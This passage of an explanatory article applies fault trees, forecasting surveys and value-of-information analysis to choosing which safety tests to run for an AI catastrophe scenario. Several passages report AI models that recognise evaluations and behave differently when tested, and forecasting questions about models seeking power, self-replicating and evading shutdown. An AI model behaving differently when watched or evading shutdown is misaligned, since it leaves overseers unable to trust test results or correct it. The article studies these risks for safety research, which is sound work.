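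Considering all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first made snap judgments, spending about a minute on each. The researchers put 13 questions in a longer survey in July 2023, with about 20 minutes for each, and later added others. Eleven experts joined the same eight superforecasters for this survey, but only four to six experts answered each question. On average, the superforecasters gave the catastrophe a 0.25% probability and the experts gave it 16.8%.

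The researchers used the superforecasters' answers to compare 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

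This is a good result for the whole procedure, but it isn't a clean comparison of experts with websites. Most of the interview questions, unlike the popular ones, had been selected for high scores, and some of those scores came from the same superforecasters who later rated the questions again. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that forecasting sites aren't designed to find questions that bear on a larger one. People may simply be curious about when a machine will pass a Turing test.

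Even the best questions would remove only a small part of the uncertainty. The highest average among the superforecasters was 6.34% of the maximum, for whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. The experts' highest average was 14.71%, for whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 that was both generally capable and apparently aligned with the goals its developers intended.

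These figures are far below the 65.2% for A in the small example, partly because that example has only four prerequisites, all close to the harm, and the scenario cannot happen without A. The survey questions concern events that may come decades before the outcome, and most are signs of danger rather than prerequisites. Testing a true prerequisite should remove more uncertainty than a typical survey question. But a team that expects one experiment to remove most of its uncertainty about a threat should check whether its fault tree is really as short as it looks.

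### How one forecaster can decide a ranking

The superforecasters' second-ranked question was whether AI systems would, by 2030, keep large numbers of people from such things as voting, moving freely or using their money. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum across eight people, but one person's figure was 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Without that one forecaster, the question would have ranked well down the list. The forecaster gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the event a probability of 0.5%, but would raise the forecast of catastrophe to 10% if the event happened.

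The 25% also depends on the measure. If the event does not happen, the forecast falls to 0.05%. The formula then gives 25.1% by entropy, which agrees with the report, but only 4.9% by variance. Entropy uses a logarithmic scale, on which a hundredfold rise is a huge update even if it ends at 10%, and halving a tiny probability also matters. That halving barely changes the Brier score, and a forecast of 10% still has a lot of variance.

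So the agreement in Alice's case does not extend to the rare catastrophes that much AI safety research is about. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the logarithmic version because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand beliefs about small risks. A company comparing expected losses might well disagree, since the second change adds thirty times as much probability of the harm. Whoever ranks tests for a rare scenario should calculate both shares and be suspicious of a test that scores high on only one.

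McCaslin and colleagues report averages despite such outliers because an extreme opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. As a check, they also resampled the respondents many times and counted how often each question beat the others. Among the questions with dates after 2030, the clear winner was whether developers would shut down an expensive AI system because it had sought power, for instance by hoarding resources. It won 87% of its comparisons, although its average score was 1.59%. The question with the 6.34% average won 67%. The count of wins seems the better guide for choosing a first test, because it favors questions that several people would learn from. Neither measure is firm, since no difference between the average scores in the main survey was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

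In the study, five colleagues who knew the experts' views well filtered the questions for them, because the experts' time was scarce. The colleagues' choices were a poor guide to what the experts found informative. One question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. A safety team that wants to convince a sceptical regulator should ask the regulator what evidence would count, and get the answer in numbers, rather than guess.

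### What two opposed camps would learn from

For the second study, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum and in video calls, and proposed questions that might explain their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants forecast the probability of catastrophe, which here covered both extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.1% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

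The researchers collected forecasts on 33 questions at about ten minutes each and on four at about an hour each. The median member of either camp would have learned nothing from the answers to six of the questions. One of the six asked whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Another asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources. Both camps considered that tendency central to the debate, and the worried group's median probability for the demonstrations was 65%, so p(1 − p) in the variance formula was large. But the importance was zero, because the median forecast of catastrophe would have been the same with or without the demonstrations. One participant remarked that they would not be very difficult to produce. A team can therefore choose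 the right prerequisite and still design an experiment whose result would not change the forecast.

The report separates informative questions from what it calls red flags, which are events that would alarm people if they happened, however unlikely they are. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the sceptics' median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. This thirteenfold increase corresponds to a high risk achievement worth. But the sceptics gave the event only about a 0.25% chance, and their median score for it was 0.01% of the maximum. An event with such a low score may still be important to watch for, but waiting for it will probably teach people little.

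The most promising question for reducing the disagreement concerned the organisation now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. Would it or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory? To see how far an answer would bring people together, the researchers considered all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. In the middle pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, the sceptic put the catastrophe at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%. Their forecasts for this question were:

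| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe, if found | Catastrophe, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If evaluators find these capabilities, the gap between the two grows from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. The researchers combined the two opinions into a 22% chance that evaluators will find them, which makes the expected disagreement fall by 5.35%. They measure disagreement by how much each person's logarithmic score would improve by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. Weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives an average of 21.7 points, a fall of about 4.5%, while the report gives 21.48. On either calculation, one of the best short-term questions in the study would close the gap by about one percentage point. Almost all of the convergence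 comes from the worried side becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing.

People with different beliefs often have good reason to test different things. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most informative question for 2030, for both the sceptics and the worried group, was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the worried group they were five named researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The two groups' other top questions did not overlap. The sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power, while the worried group's were mostly about alignment.

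The two groups' top questions are less separate than the report suggests, because it ranks questions by their absolute scores. By share of the maximum, the question about METR ranks second for the sceptics, at 0.90%, and it is in the worried group's top five on either scale, with a share of 1.35%. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities may therefore be closer to a test both groups would find informative than the two lists imply. This is uncertain, because the sceptics' median share was 0.05% when the researchers asked almost the same question earlier in the ten-minute round.

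### Stated and observed updates

All these numbers are people's own estimates of what they would learn. The samples are small, and participants had to judge tiny probabilities many decades ahead, then say how those would change in circumstances they had never seen. McCaslin and colleagues caution against giving the ratings too much weight. The forecasts that the ratings start from can also change a lot. Between July 2023 and a further survey in early 2024, two superforecasters raised their forecasts of catastrophe about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average went from 0.25% to 0.94%. Few of the questions in the main survey would have moved the average that much.

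People may also misjudge what will change their forecasts, though the evidence is slight. Six members of the worried group lowered their forecasts during the eight weeks, and three of them cited the growing response of governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Yet for that group's median member, questions about regulation and public concern scored below half a percent of the maximum. Three people are a small sample, and the events of spring 2023 did not match the wording of any question.

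The direct way to check stated updates is to wait until the questions resolve and see whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues list this among their next steps, but most of the collaboration's questions, and many of the interview questions, run until 2030 or later. Dai and colleagues, three of whom are affiliated with the institute, used a quicker method. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Eight language models each proposed a nearer-term question for each of these. A separate AI system then established when and how each proposed question was answered, and the researchers compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before and after the answer.

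This replaces stated updates with observed ones, but only one answer comes true, so nobody sees how the price would have moved after the other. Dai and colleagues therefore cannot score a single question reliably, and instead average the divergence over all of a model's questions. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the question, so they compared the models with a baseline that uses randomly chosen times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 beat this baseline only narrowly, and the weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from it. Finding a question whose answer will visibly change a well-informed forecast seems to be hard even on topics with plenty of news.

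No market sets a price on whether a particular unreleased model has an unintended goal, but a safety team can make the same comparison on a small scale. Its members would write down P(T) and both conditional forecasts before each test, then make a new forecast after seeing the result.

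## Whether the result would change a decision

A test can greatly change a team's forecast without changing what the team does. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a real case in which the task was to choose the best region for a site. Learning two of the model's inputs would have made the probability of exposure considerably less uncertain. But the same region came out best for every combination of values those inputs could take, so learning them would have had no value for the decision. Learning all the uncertain inputs would have had no value either.

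The value of information, the expected loss avoided by seeing a result before deciding, puts a number on this.

### Working out what a test is worth

The calculation needs a decision, so suppose the company is deciding whether to buy a safeguard that fully prevents the scenario. The scenario would cost the company 100 units, which might be millions of dollars, and the safeguard costs m units. To value a test, the team first finds the company's lowest expected loss without the test. It then finds the lowest expected loss after each possible result and averages those losses, weighting each by the probability of its result. The value of the test is the expected loss without it minus that average.

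Suppose the safeguard costs m = 20. Without it, the company expects to lose 0.126 × 100 = 12.6, which is less than 20, so its best choice today is to go without. Now suppose the company can first run a perfect test of A. If the test shows that the model has an unintended goal, P(T) rises to 0.63 and the expected loss without the safeguard rises to 63, so the company pays 20 for the safeguard. If the test shows no such goal, the scenario cannot happen, so the company skips the safeguard and loses nothing. The probability of an unintended goal is 0.2, so the expected loss with the test is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4, and the test is worth 12.6 − 4 = 8.6.

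A perfect test of B cannot raise the expected loss above 14, which is less than the safeguard's cost of 20, so the company would go without the safeguard whatever the result. Its expected loss with the test is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 0 = 12.6, the same as before, so the test is worth nothing. Tests of C and D could raise the expected loss to 18, which is still too low to justify the safeguard.

The company buys the safeguard whenever 100 × P(T) is greater than m, so its decision threshold is m/100, or 0.20 in this case. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) studies the same kind of choice for an engineer who must either accept a structure or replace it. The engineer's threshold is the cost of replacement divided by the cost of failure. A result has value only if it moves the probability of failure across the threshold, and its value is then the gap between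 the expected loss from failure and the cost of replacement. In one of the paper's examples, failure costs 100 times as much as replacement, so the threshold is 0.01. The structure's failure probability is 0.0074, so the engineer accepts it, and only a result that raises the probability above 0.01 has value. For the company, the gap is 63 − 20 = 43 when a test finds an unintended goal. That happens one time in five, so the test's expected value is again 8.6.

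The table gives the value of each perfect test at three thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action without a test | Go without | Go without | Buy the safeguard |
| Expected loss without a test | 12.6 | 12.6 | 6 |
| Value of testing A | 8.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Value of testing B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Value of testing C | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Value of testing D | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
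| Value of learning whether T will happen | 10.1 | 10.7 | 5.2 |

When the safeguard costs 15, tests of C and D become useful. If either prerequisite holds, the expected loss is 18, so buying the safeguard saves 3. C has a 0.5 chance of holding and D has a 0.4 chance. A test of B still would not change the decision, because the expected loss if B holds is 14, slightly less than the safeguard costs.

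When the safeguard costs only 6, the company would buy it without a test, so a test helps only if it could show that the company doesn't need the safeguard. A negative result for A or B would save the 6, because the scenario could no longer happen. The team puts the probability of such a result at 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. A negative result would leave an expected loss of 7.2 for C or 9 for D. Both exceed 6, so the company would still buy the safeguard.

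The last row of the table is an upper limit. If the company could find out for certain whether the scenario will happen, it would buy a safeguard costing 20 only 12.6% of the time, at an expected cost of 2.52. That knowledge is therefore worth 12.6 − 2.52 = 10.08, and no experiment that bears on T can be worth more for this decision. The lower limit, before subtracting the cost of the test, is zero, because the company can always ignore the result.

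This method also works for an imperfect safeguard. If the safeguard prevented the harm only half the time, the company would compare its price with half the expected loss, and the threshold would double. A safeguard that costs 6 would then be worth buying only if P(T) were above 0.12.

### Why B and C change places

B is worth nothing at a threshold of 0.15 and C is worth nothing at 0.06, so neither is simply the better test. Lin, Song and Pozzi (2021), in *Optimal inspection of binary systems via value of information analysis*, explain why such reversals happen. They wanted to know which component of a system, such as a gas pipeline network, an operator should inspect first. For each inspection they look at the interval between the two probabilities of failure that it could lead to. In the example, the intervals for perfect tests are:

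| | P(T) if it does not hold | P(T) if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.072 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The width of each interval is the prerequisite's Birnbaum importance. The interval's position also matters. If the threshold lies outside the interval, both test results fall on the same side of the threshold and lead to the same action, so the test is worthless. A threshold of 0.15 lies inside C's interval and above B's, while 0.06 lies inside B's interval and below C's.

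If one interval contains another, the test with the wider interval is worth at least as much for any decision in which the loss depends only on the action taken and whether the scenario occurs, however many actions there are and whatever they cost. A graph of expected loss against P(T) shows why. Each action is a straight line on the graph. Going without the safeguard gives a line that rises from 0 to 100, and buying it gives a flat line at m. The company chooses the action with the lowest line at each P(T), so its lowest expected loss may flatten or turn down as P(T) increases, but its slope never increases.

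A test moves P(T) to one end of its interval or the other. The expected loss with the test is the height, at today's P(T), of the straight line joining the points on the path above those two ends. The test's value is how far this line lies below the path at today's P(T). Because the path never gets steeper, moving either end of the interval outwards can lower the line at today's P(T) but never raise it, so the wider test never leaves a higher expected loss.

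A's interval contains all the others, so a perfect test of A is worth at least as much as a perfect test of any other prerequisite, whatever the threshold. The team can conclude this without knowing what the safeguard is or what it costs. C's interval contains D's, so a perfect test of C is worth at least as much as a perfect test of D.

The intervals for B and C overlap, but neither contains the other. Lin and colleagues show that in this situation there is always one decision that favours the first test and another that favours the second. A decision favours a test if its threshold lies inside that test's interval and outside the other's. For the company's choice, B is worth more than C at any threshold below 0.09. At 0.09 both are worth 0.9, and between 0.09 and 0.18 C is worth more. From 0.18 upwards, neither is worth anything.

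A numerical example from the same paper shows that a wide interval can mislead when it does not contain the interval it is compared with. One component fails with probability 1% and another with probability 20%. The whole system fails with probability 0.5% if both work, 2.5% if one is broken and 90% if both are, which gives an overall probability of 1.09%. Inspecting the first component would change that figure to 0.90% if the component works or 20% if it is broken. Inspecting the second would change it to 0.52% or 3.38%.

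The first component has nearly seven times the Birnbaum importance of the second, and inspecting it removes nearly three times as much variance. But if the threshold is 1.09%, the operator is undecided about whether to repair the system, and inspecting the second component is worth more. It has 42% of the value of knowing for certain whether the system will fail, compared with 17% for inspecting the first. Finding the first component broken would be far more alarming, but the operator expects that only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for the second. The first component is better to inspect only if the threshold is above 2.5%.

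A safety team can face the same problem with a prerequisite that is unlikely but would be dramatic if confirmed. That prerequisite may rank first on both importance and uncertainty removed, yet still be the wrong one to test when a modest change in P(T) would be enough to change the decision.

### Two rules that need no threshold

For two simple kinds of scenario, one interval always contains all the others, so the best first test does not depend on the threshold. Lin and colleagues prove this for parallel and series systems. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, so it corresponds to a scenario that needs all its prerequisites together. A series system fails as soon as any component fails, which corresponds to a scenario that any one prerequisite can produce. In terms of prerequisites, the rules are:

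- If the scenario requires every prerequisite, test the least probable one first.
- If each prerequisite is enough by itself, test the most probable one first.

The proofs are short when the tests are perfect. Let p be the probability of the prerequisite being tested. In a pure conjunction, a negative result on any prerequisite reduces the scenario's probability to 0, so every interval starts at 0. A positive result raises it from P(T) to P(T) / p, because the scenario never happens without this prerequisite. The top of the interval is highest for the least probable prerequisite, so its interval contains all the others.

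Among alternatives that each suffice, a positive result raises the probability of the scenario to 1, so every interval ends at 1. For the other end, consider the probability that the scenario does not happen. That requires the tested prerequisite to be false, so after a negative result this probability becomes (1 − P(T)) / (1 − p), and the scenario's own probability becomes

1 − (1 − P(T)) / (1 − p).

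This falls as p rises. The most probable alternative therefore has the lowest starting point, and its interval contains the others.

Both proofs allow the prerequisites to depend on one another in any way, which is a considerable advantage for AI scenarios. The rules also hold when tests are imperfect, provided that every test has the same error rates.

Most real trees mix the two structures, but the rules still settle some of the comparisons. The first proof requires only that the scenario cannot happen without the prerequisite, so it applies to A and B even though the tree branches into two routes elsewhere, and it ranks A ahead of B. C and D can first be compared at the OR gate alone. At least one route is open with probability 0.7, and the formula gives intervals from 0.4 to 1 for C and from 0.5 to 1 for D. A and B are independent of both routes and hold together with probability 0.18,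 so multiplying by 0.18 gives the intervals for the whole scenario, and C's interval still contains D's.

Another result in the paper covers B and C, which the rules do not compare. Suppose a scenario requires X and at least one of Y and Z. If X is less likely than "at least one of Y and Z", X's interval contains the intervals of the other two. In the company's scenario B corresponds to X, but its probability of 0.9 is higher than the 0.7 chance that a route is open, so the condition is not met. If the team had put B at 0.7 or lower, B would have been worth at least as much as C at every threshold.

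Now suppose that X can produce the scenario by itself, and that Y and Z can produce it only together. The interval for X is certain to contain those for Y and Z only if X is at least as likely as Y and Z both holding. If X is almost impossible, testing it will hardly ever find anything.

All these results assume that the company responds to the scenario as a whole. If the company can deal with prerequisites one by one, it also matters which of them hold. Suppose the team knows that exactly one of the two routes is open, with an equal chance for each, and that closing a route costs 5. A test of C leaves P(T) at 0.18 whatever the result, so it removes no uncertainty about the scenario, but it shows which route is open. Without the test, the company's cheapest plan is to close both routes for 10, because closing only one would cost 5 and leave an expected loss of 9. With the test, the company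 can close only the open route for 5, so the test is worth 5.

Separate remedies can also reverse the rule for alternatives. For example, the company might face two independent prerequisites, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25, either of which would cause a loss of 100. It can remove each for 20, and without a test it would remove both for 40. Testing the more probable one saves 20 if the result is negative, which happens 40% of the time, so the test is worth 8. Testing the less probable one saves 20 in 75% of cases, so it is worth 15. The second test is better because it is more likely to show that a remedy the company would otherwise pay for is unnecessary.

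The rule for conjunctions is more robust. When a scenario needs all its prerequisites, removing any one of them prevents it, so the company only has to consider the cheapest remedy. It again chooses between paying for that remedy and accepting the risk.

### An importance measure with a threshold in it

Some decision-makers announce their threshold in advance. The US astronaut office, for example, requires a probability below one in a thousand that a space mission will lose its crew. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, use such limits to build an importance measure that they call decision worth. The decision-maker accepts a system if P(T) is below the threshold t and otherwise rejects it. With P1 and P0 again standing for the probability of the scenario with the prerequisite true and false,

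decision worth = min(P(T), t) − p × min(P1, t) − (1 − p) × min(P0, t).

For A at a threshold of 0.20, this gives 0.126 − 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.086. Multiplying by the loss of 100 gives 8.6, as in the table. P1 is P(T) multiplied by the prerequisite's risk achievement worth, and P0 is P(T) divided by its risk reduction worth. Standard software for nuclear risk analysis reports both measures, so an analyst can calculate decision worth without running the model again.

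Borgonovo and Cillo designed the measure for cases where the decision-maker's preferences are hard to learn in detail. Only two outcomes matter, so they score no accident as 1 and an accident as 0, which suits anyone who would rather avoid the accident. They argue that this also overcomes the problem of having several decision-makers, but that is true only if all of them accept the same threshold. The threshold expresses how bad the harm is compared with the cost of avoiding it, and people disagree about that. Two regulators with thresholds of 0.06 and 0.15 would still rank B and C in opposite orders.

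The decision worth of a prerequisite forms a triangle when plotted against the threshold. It is zero up to P0, rises with a slope of 1 − p until the threshold equals P(T), then falls with a slope of p and reaches zero at P1. The peak, where a test is most valuable, is also where the decision is closest. The decision worth there is p(1 − p) × I, where I is the Birnbaum importance. In the company's units, that is 10.1 for A, 2.7 for C, 2.2 for D and 1.3 for B. A prerequisite that scores zero at the peak scores zero at every threshold, so the analyst can drop it from the list.

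The same paper gives a quick way to see how close a prerequisite is to changing the decision. The company is indifferent about buying the safeguard when the prerequisite's probability equals (t − P0) / (P1 − P0). At a threshold of 0.15, this break-even probability is 0.24 for A. The team's estimate for A is 0.2, so a small upward revision would justify buying the safeguard. For C, the break-even probability is 0.72 and the team's estimate is 0.5. For B it is above 1, so no revision to B's probability alone would justify buying the safeguard.

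Borgonovo and Cillo applied the measure to a risk analysis of the Advanced Test Reactor, using a model with 48 basic events for an accident in which the reactor loses its coolant. When they set the threshold equal to the calculated risk, the ranking by decision worth was similar to the ranking by risk reduction worth, but agreed poorly with the ranking by risk achievement worth. When they lowered the threshold so that the regulator would reject the design, only the failure of a particular pump had any decision worth, although other events were also significant by conventional measures. With the threshold at a tenth of the calculated risk, no single event could reverse the rejection, but a group of ten could.

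When they raised the threshold above the calculated risk, so that the design was acceptable, the ranking moved closer to the one given by risk achievement worth, because a component's failure could now change the decision from acceptance to rejection. Similarly, at a threshold of 0.20 the company needs to know what could make the scenario more likely, and at 0.06 it needs to know what could make the scenario less likely.

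High importance therefore doesn't guarantee that an event matters to the decision. Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018) later examined when components that are significant for safety are also significant for the decision, and applied their results to a NASA model.

In the reactor study, Borgonovo and Cillo also treat decision worth as a guide to which components an operator should improve. Decision worth identifies the right candidates after a rejection, since perfecting a component can reverse the decision only if P0 is below the threshold. The size of the score is a poorer guide, because it includes the probability that the component is already working. At a threshold of 0.06, A scores 4.8 and B scores 0.6, but making either one impossible would save the company 6. The scores differ because a test is more likely to show that A is false.

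### Research that serves no single decision

One objection is that much research isn't tied to a decision threshold. A study of whether training gives models unintended goals might affect a developer's next release, a regulator's rules and another laboratory's choice of training method. It may also eventually inform decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Borgonovo and Cillo acknowledge a similar difficulty in engineering, where the analyst sometimes doesn't know who the decision-maker will be. A team that insisted on naming a decision first might neglect basic research in favour of work relevant to next month's release.

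Sometimes the team does not have to name a decision. A's interval contains the others, so a perfect test of A is the best first choice for every decision that depends on whether the scenario happens. Only B's rank depends on the threshold.

Where intervals do cross, the team can average the value of each test over the decisions it considers plausible. Suppose it has no idea what the threshold will be and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average decision worth is then the area of the triangle described above. Its base is I and its height is p(1 − p) × I, so the area is

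½ × I² × p(1 − p).

This is exactly half the variance that a perfect test removes, so a team with no idea what the threshold is can rank tests by how much variance they remove. The order is then A, C, D, B.

Straub and colleagues connect the two quantities in another way. If the decision is to choose a number and the loss is its squared error, the value of information equals the variance the information removes. A forecaster graded by the Brier score faces this decision.

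But an even spread of thresholds from 0 to 1 is a strange assumption for a serious harm, because it gives someone who would tolerate a 90% chance of the scenario as much weight as someone who would act at 1%. If the team instead spreads the thresholds evenly between 0 and 0.1, B moves from last place to second, and the average values are 4.0 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.03 for D.

Entropy also corresponds to an average over thresholds, with weights proportional to 1 / (t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. B ranked second by entropy and last by variance because testing B is most useful to people who would act on a small probability. A team that chooses between the two measures is therefore also choosing, even if unintentionally, whose decisions its research should serve.

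When the decisions differ in more than their thresholds, the team also needs a common unit for their values. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two candidates: the increase in expected utility from the information, and the highest price the decision-maker should pay for it. These two measures are certain to rank information in the same order across different decisions only if the organisation is risk-neutral.

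In the paper's example, one department can accept or decline a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Another can choose between a certain $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could learn how its own gamble would turn out before choosing. For a certain range of attitudes to risk, the first department's information ranks higher by expected utility, but the second's ranks higher by price. Price seems the better unit for comparing research requests from several departments because it is easier to combine with an organisation's other costs. USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026) describes headquarters comparing surveys proposed by different teams, and suggests that hospitals could use the same logic to decide which diagnostic tests to order.

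If several risk-neutral decision-makers will use the same test result, the team can add up what it is worth to each of them. Suppose two companies have thresholds of 0.15 and 0.06, and each stands to lose 100 from the same scenario. Testing A is worth 14.4 to the two companies combined, compared with 1.5 for C, 1.2 for D and 0.6 for B.

Averaging answers only part of the objection. The team has to invent most of the weights, and a researcher could choose weights that favour a project they already want to do. The average also covers only the actions on the team's list. A study of unintended goals might lead to a new safeguard, such as a method for removing them, but a calculation based on today's options leaves that benefit out. Research that is valuable mainly because it might produce a new safeguard therefore needs a separate argument. A test that only establishes whether a prerequisite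 holds is easier to judge, and anyone who proposes one as a guide to action should be able to name at least one plausible decision that its result could change.

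## Weak and costly tests

A perfect, free test of A is the best first choice at every threshold. Real tests are imperfect and cost money, and either problem can make it better to test a less important prerequisite first.

A test's sensitivity is the chance that it gives a positive result when the prerequisite holds, and its false-positive rate is the chance that it does so when the prerequisite does not hold. Suppose the team's test for an unintended goal has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. The team currently gives A a probability of 0.2, so if it held the same beliefs about each of 1,000 models, it would expect 200 to have such a goal. The test would flag 120 of those and 240 of the other 800. Only a third of the 360 flagged models would have the goal, so a positive result raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.333. Of the 640 models the test clears, 80 would have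 the goal, so a negative result lowers the probability to 0.125.

The same count for any test gives Bayes' rule. With p for the probability of A, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate,

P(A, given a positive result) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

If the result gives no information about B, C or D, P(T) is still 0.63 times the probability of A. P(T) becomes 0.21 after a positive result and 0.079 after a negative one, whereas a perfect test would take it to 0.63 or 0.

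At a threshold of 0.20, the safeguard costs 20, and the expected loss without it after a positive result is now 21. Buying it therefore saves only 1. The team expects a positive result 36% of the time, so the test's value falls from 8.6 to 0.36. At a threshold of 0.15, the safeguard costs 15, so buying it saves 6 and the test's value falls from 9.6 to 2.16. At 0.06, the safeguard costs 6, and the expected loss without it is 7.9 even after a negative result. The company buys the safeguard whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

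*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) analyses tests of this kind for engineers who look for cracks and corrosion without damaging the structure. If an engineer would otherwise leave a structure alone, a positive result justifies a repair only when the ratio s / f exceeds a value that depends on the costs and the prior probability. For the company, that value is 1.25 at a threshold of 0.15 and 1.86 at a threshold of 0.20. The team's test has a ratio of 2, which is only slightly above the value required at 0.20.

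The table shows how the value of testing A changes with the two error rates.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.08 | 4.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.56 | 4.56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.14 | 7.44 | 3.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

When the safeguard costs m and the threshold is above today's P(T) of 0.126, the value is

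s × (12.6 − 0.2m) − f × 0.8m,

or zero if that is negative. The first term is what the company gains by buying the safeguard when the model does have the goal, and the second is what it wastes on false alarms. At these thresholds, cutting the false-positive rate by 0.2 is worth more than raising the sensitivity by 0.2. At 0.06 the company is looking for reassurance, and misses do the damage. With a false-positive rate of 0.3, the test has no value there until its sensitivity passes 0.7.

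### Subtracting the cost

The net value of a test is its value minus its cost. Suppose the weak test of A costs 2, in the same units as the losses, and a perfect test of C costs 0.5. At a threshold of 0.15, the net value is 2.16 − 2 = 0.16 for the test of A and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 for the test of C. The team should therefore test C first, although A's Birnbaum importance is nearly six times as high. Ranking the tests by how much uncertainty they remove would also put A first, because the weak test of A removes more variance than the perfect test of C (0.0040 against 0.0029). At a threshold of 0.20, both net values are negative, and the company should run neither test.

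The order depends on error rates that a team seldom knows well. If the test of A had a sensitivity of 0.69 instead of 0.6, its net value at 0.15 would be slightly above 1.0 and A would rank first again.

Errors can change a ranking even when every test is equally poor. Lin and colleagues calculate the value of inspecting each part of a six-part network, where a network failure costs ten times as much as replacing any one part. When both error rates are 1%, the second part is the most valuable to inspect. When they raise the chance of missing a fault to 40% for all six parts, the first part becomes the most valuable. The operator in this example can replace parts one by one. The network also combines conjunctions and alternatives, so the rules for pure conjunctions and pure alternatives do not cover it.

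### Where the errors come from in AI experiments

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by finding the right prompts or tools. If elicitation is weak, a model that has a capability appears to lack it, so the test's sensitivity falls. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured an example for prerequisite B in *EvalDetectBench*. They show language models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and ask questions that reveal which ones a model takes for tests. A model's score is the chance that it judges a random evaluation transcript more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

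An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues searched for the best questions for each model and found that the fixed set had understated the ability by up to 0.08. A team that counted B as holding at 0.80 or above could therefore miss it in a model that should have scored 0.85. The fixed set worked about as well as the tailored one for GPT-5.4, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The 0.08 figure doesn't measure everything a test might miss, because it only compares two ways of asking, and there is no answer key for what a model can really recognise.

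A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, which makes any test that watches for bad behaviour less sensitive. It may also misbehave because it can tell that a simulation has no consequences, which produces a false positive. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the rate at which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because such remarks were so common that it considered its results unreliable. The rate of these remarks doesn't show how often test results are wrong, since a model may mention the test and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers have come closer to measuring the effect by suppressing the activity inside a model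 that accompanies recognising a test, and have seen its behaviour shift.

In the example, this problem makes the test less useful than one would expect from its overall sensitivity of 0.6. Suppose the test catches 96% of models with an unintended goal that cannot tell tests from real use, but only 56% of those that can. Since B has a probability of 0.9, the overall sensitivity is still 0.6. But the scenario requires B, so only the 56% rate applies. A positive result then raises P(T) to 0.196 instead of 0.21. If the threshold is 0.20, the test therefore loses the little value it had. The team should ask how often the test would catch the models that could produce the scenario.

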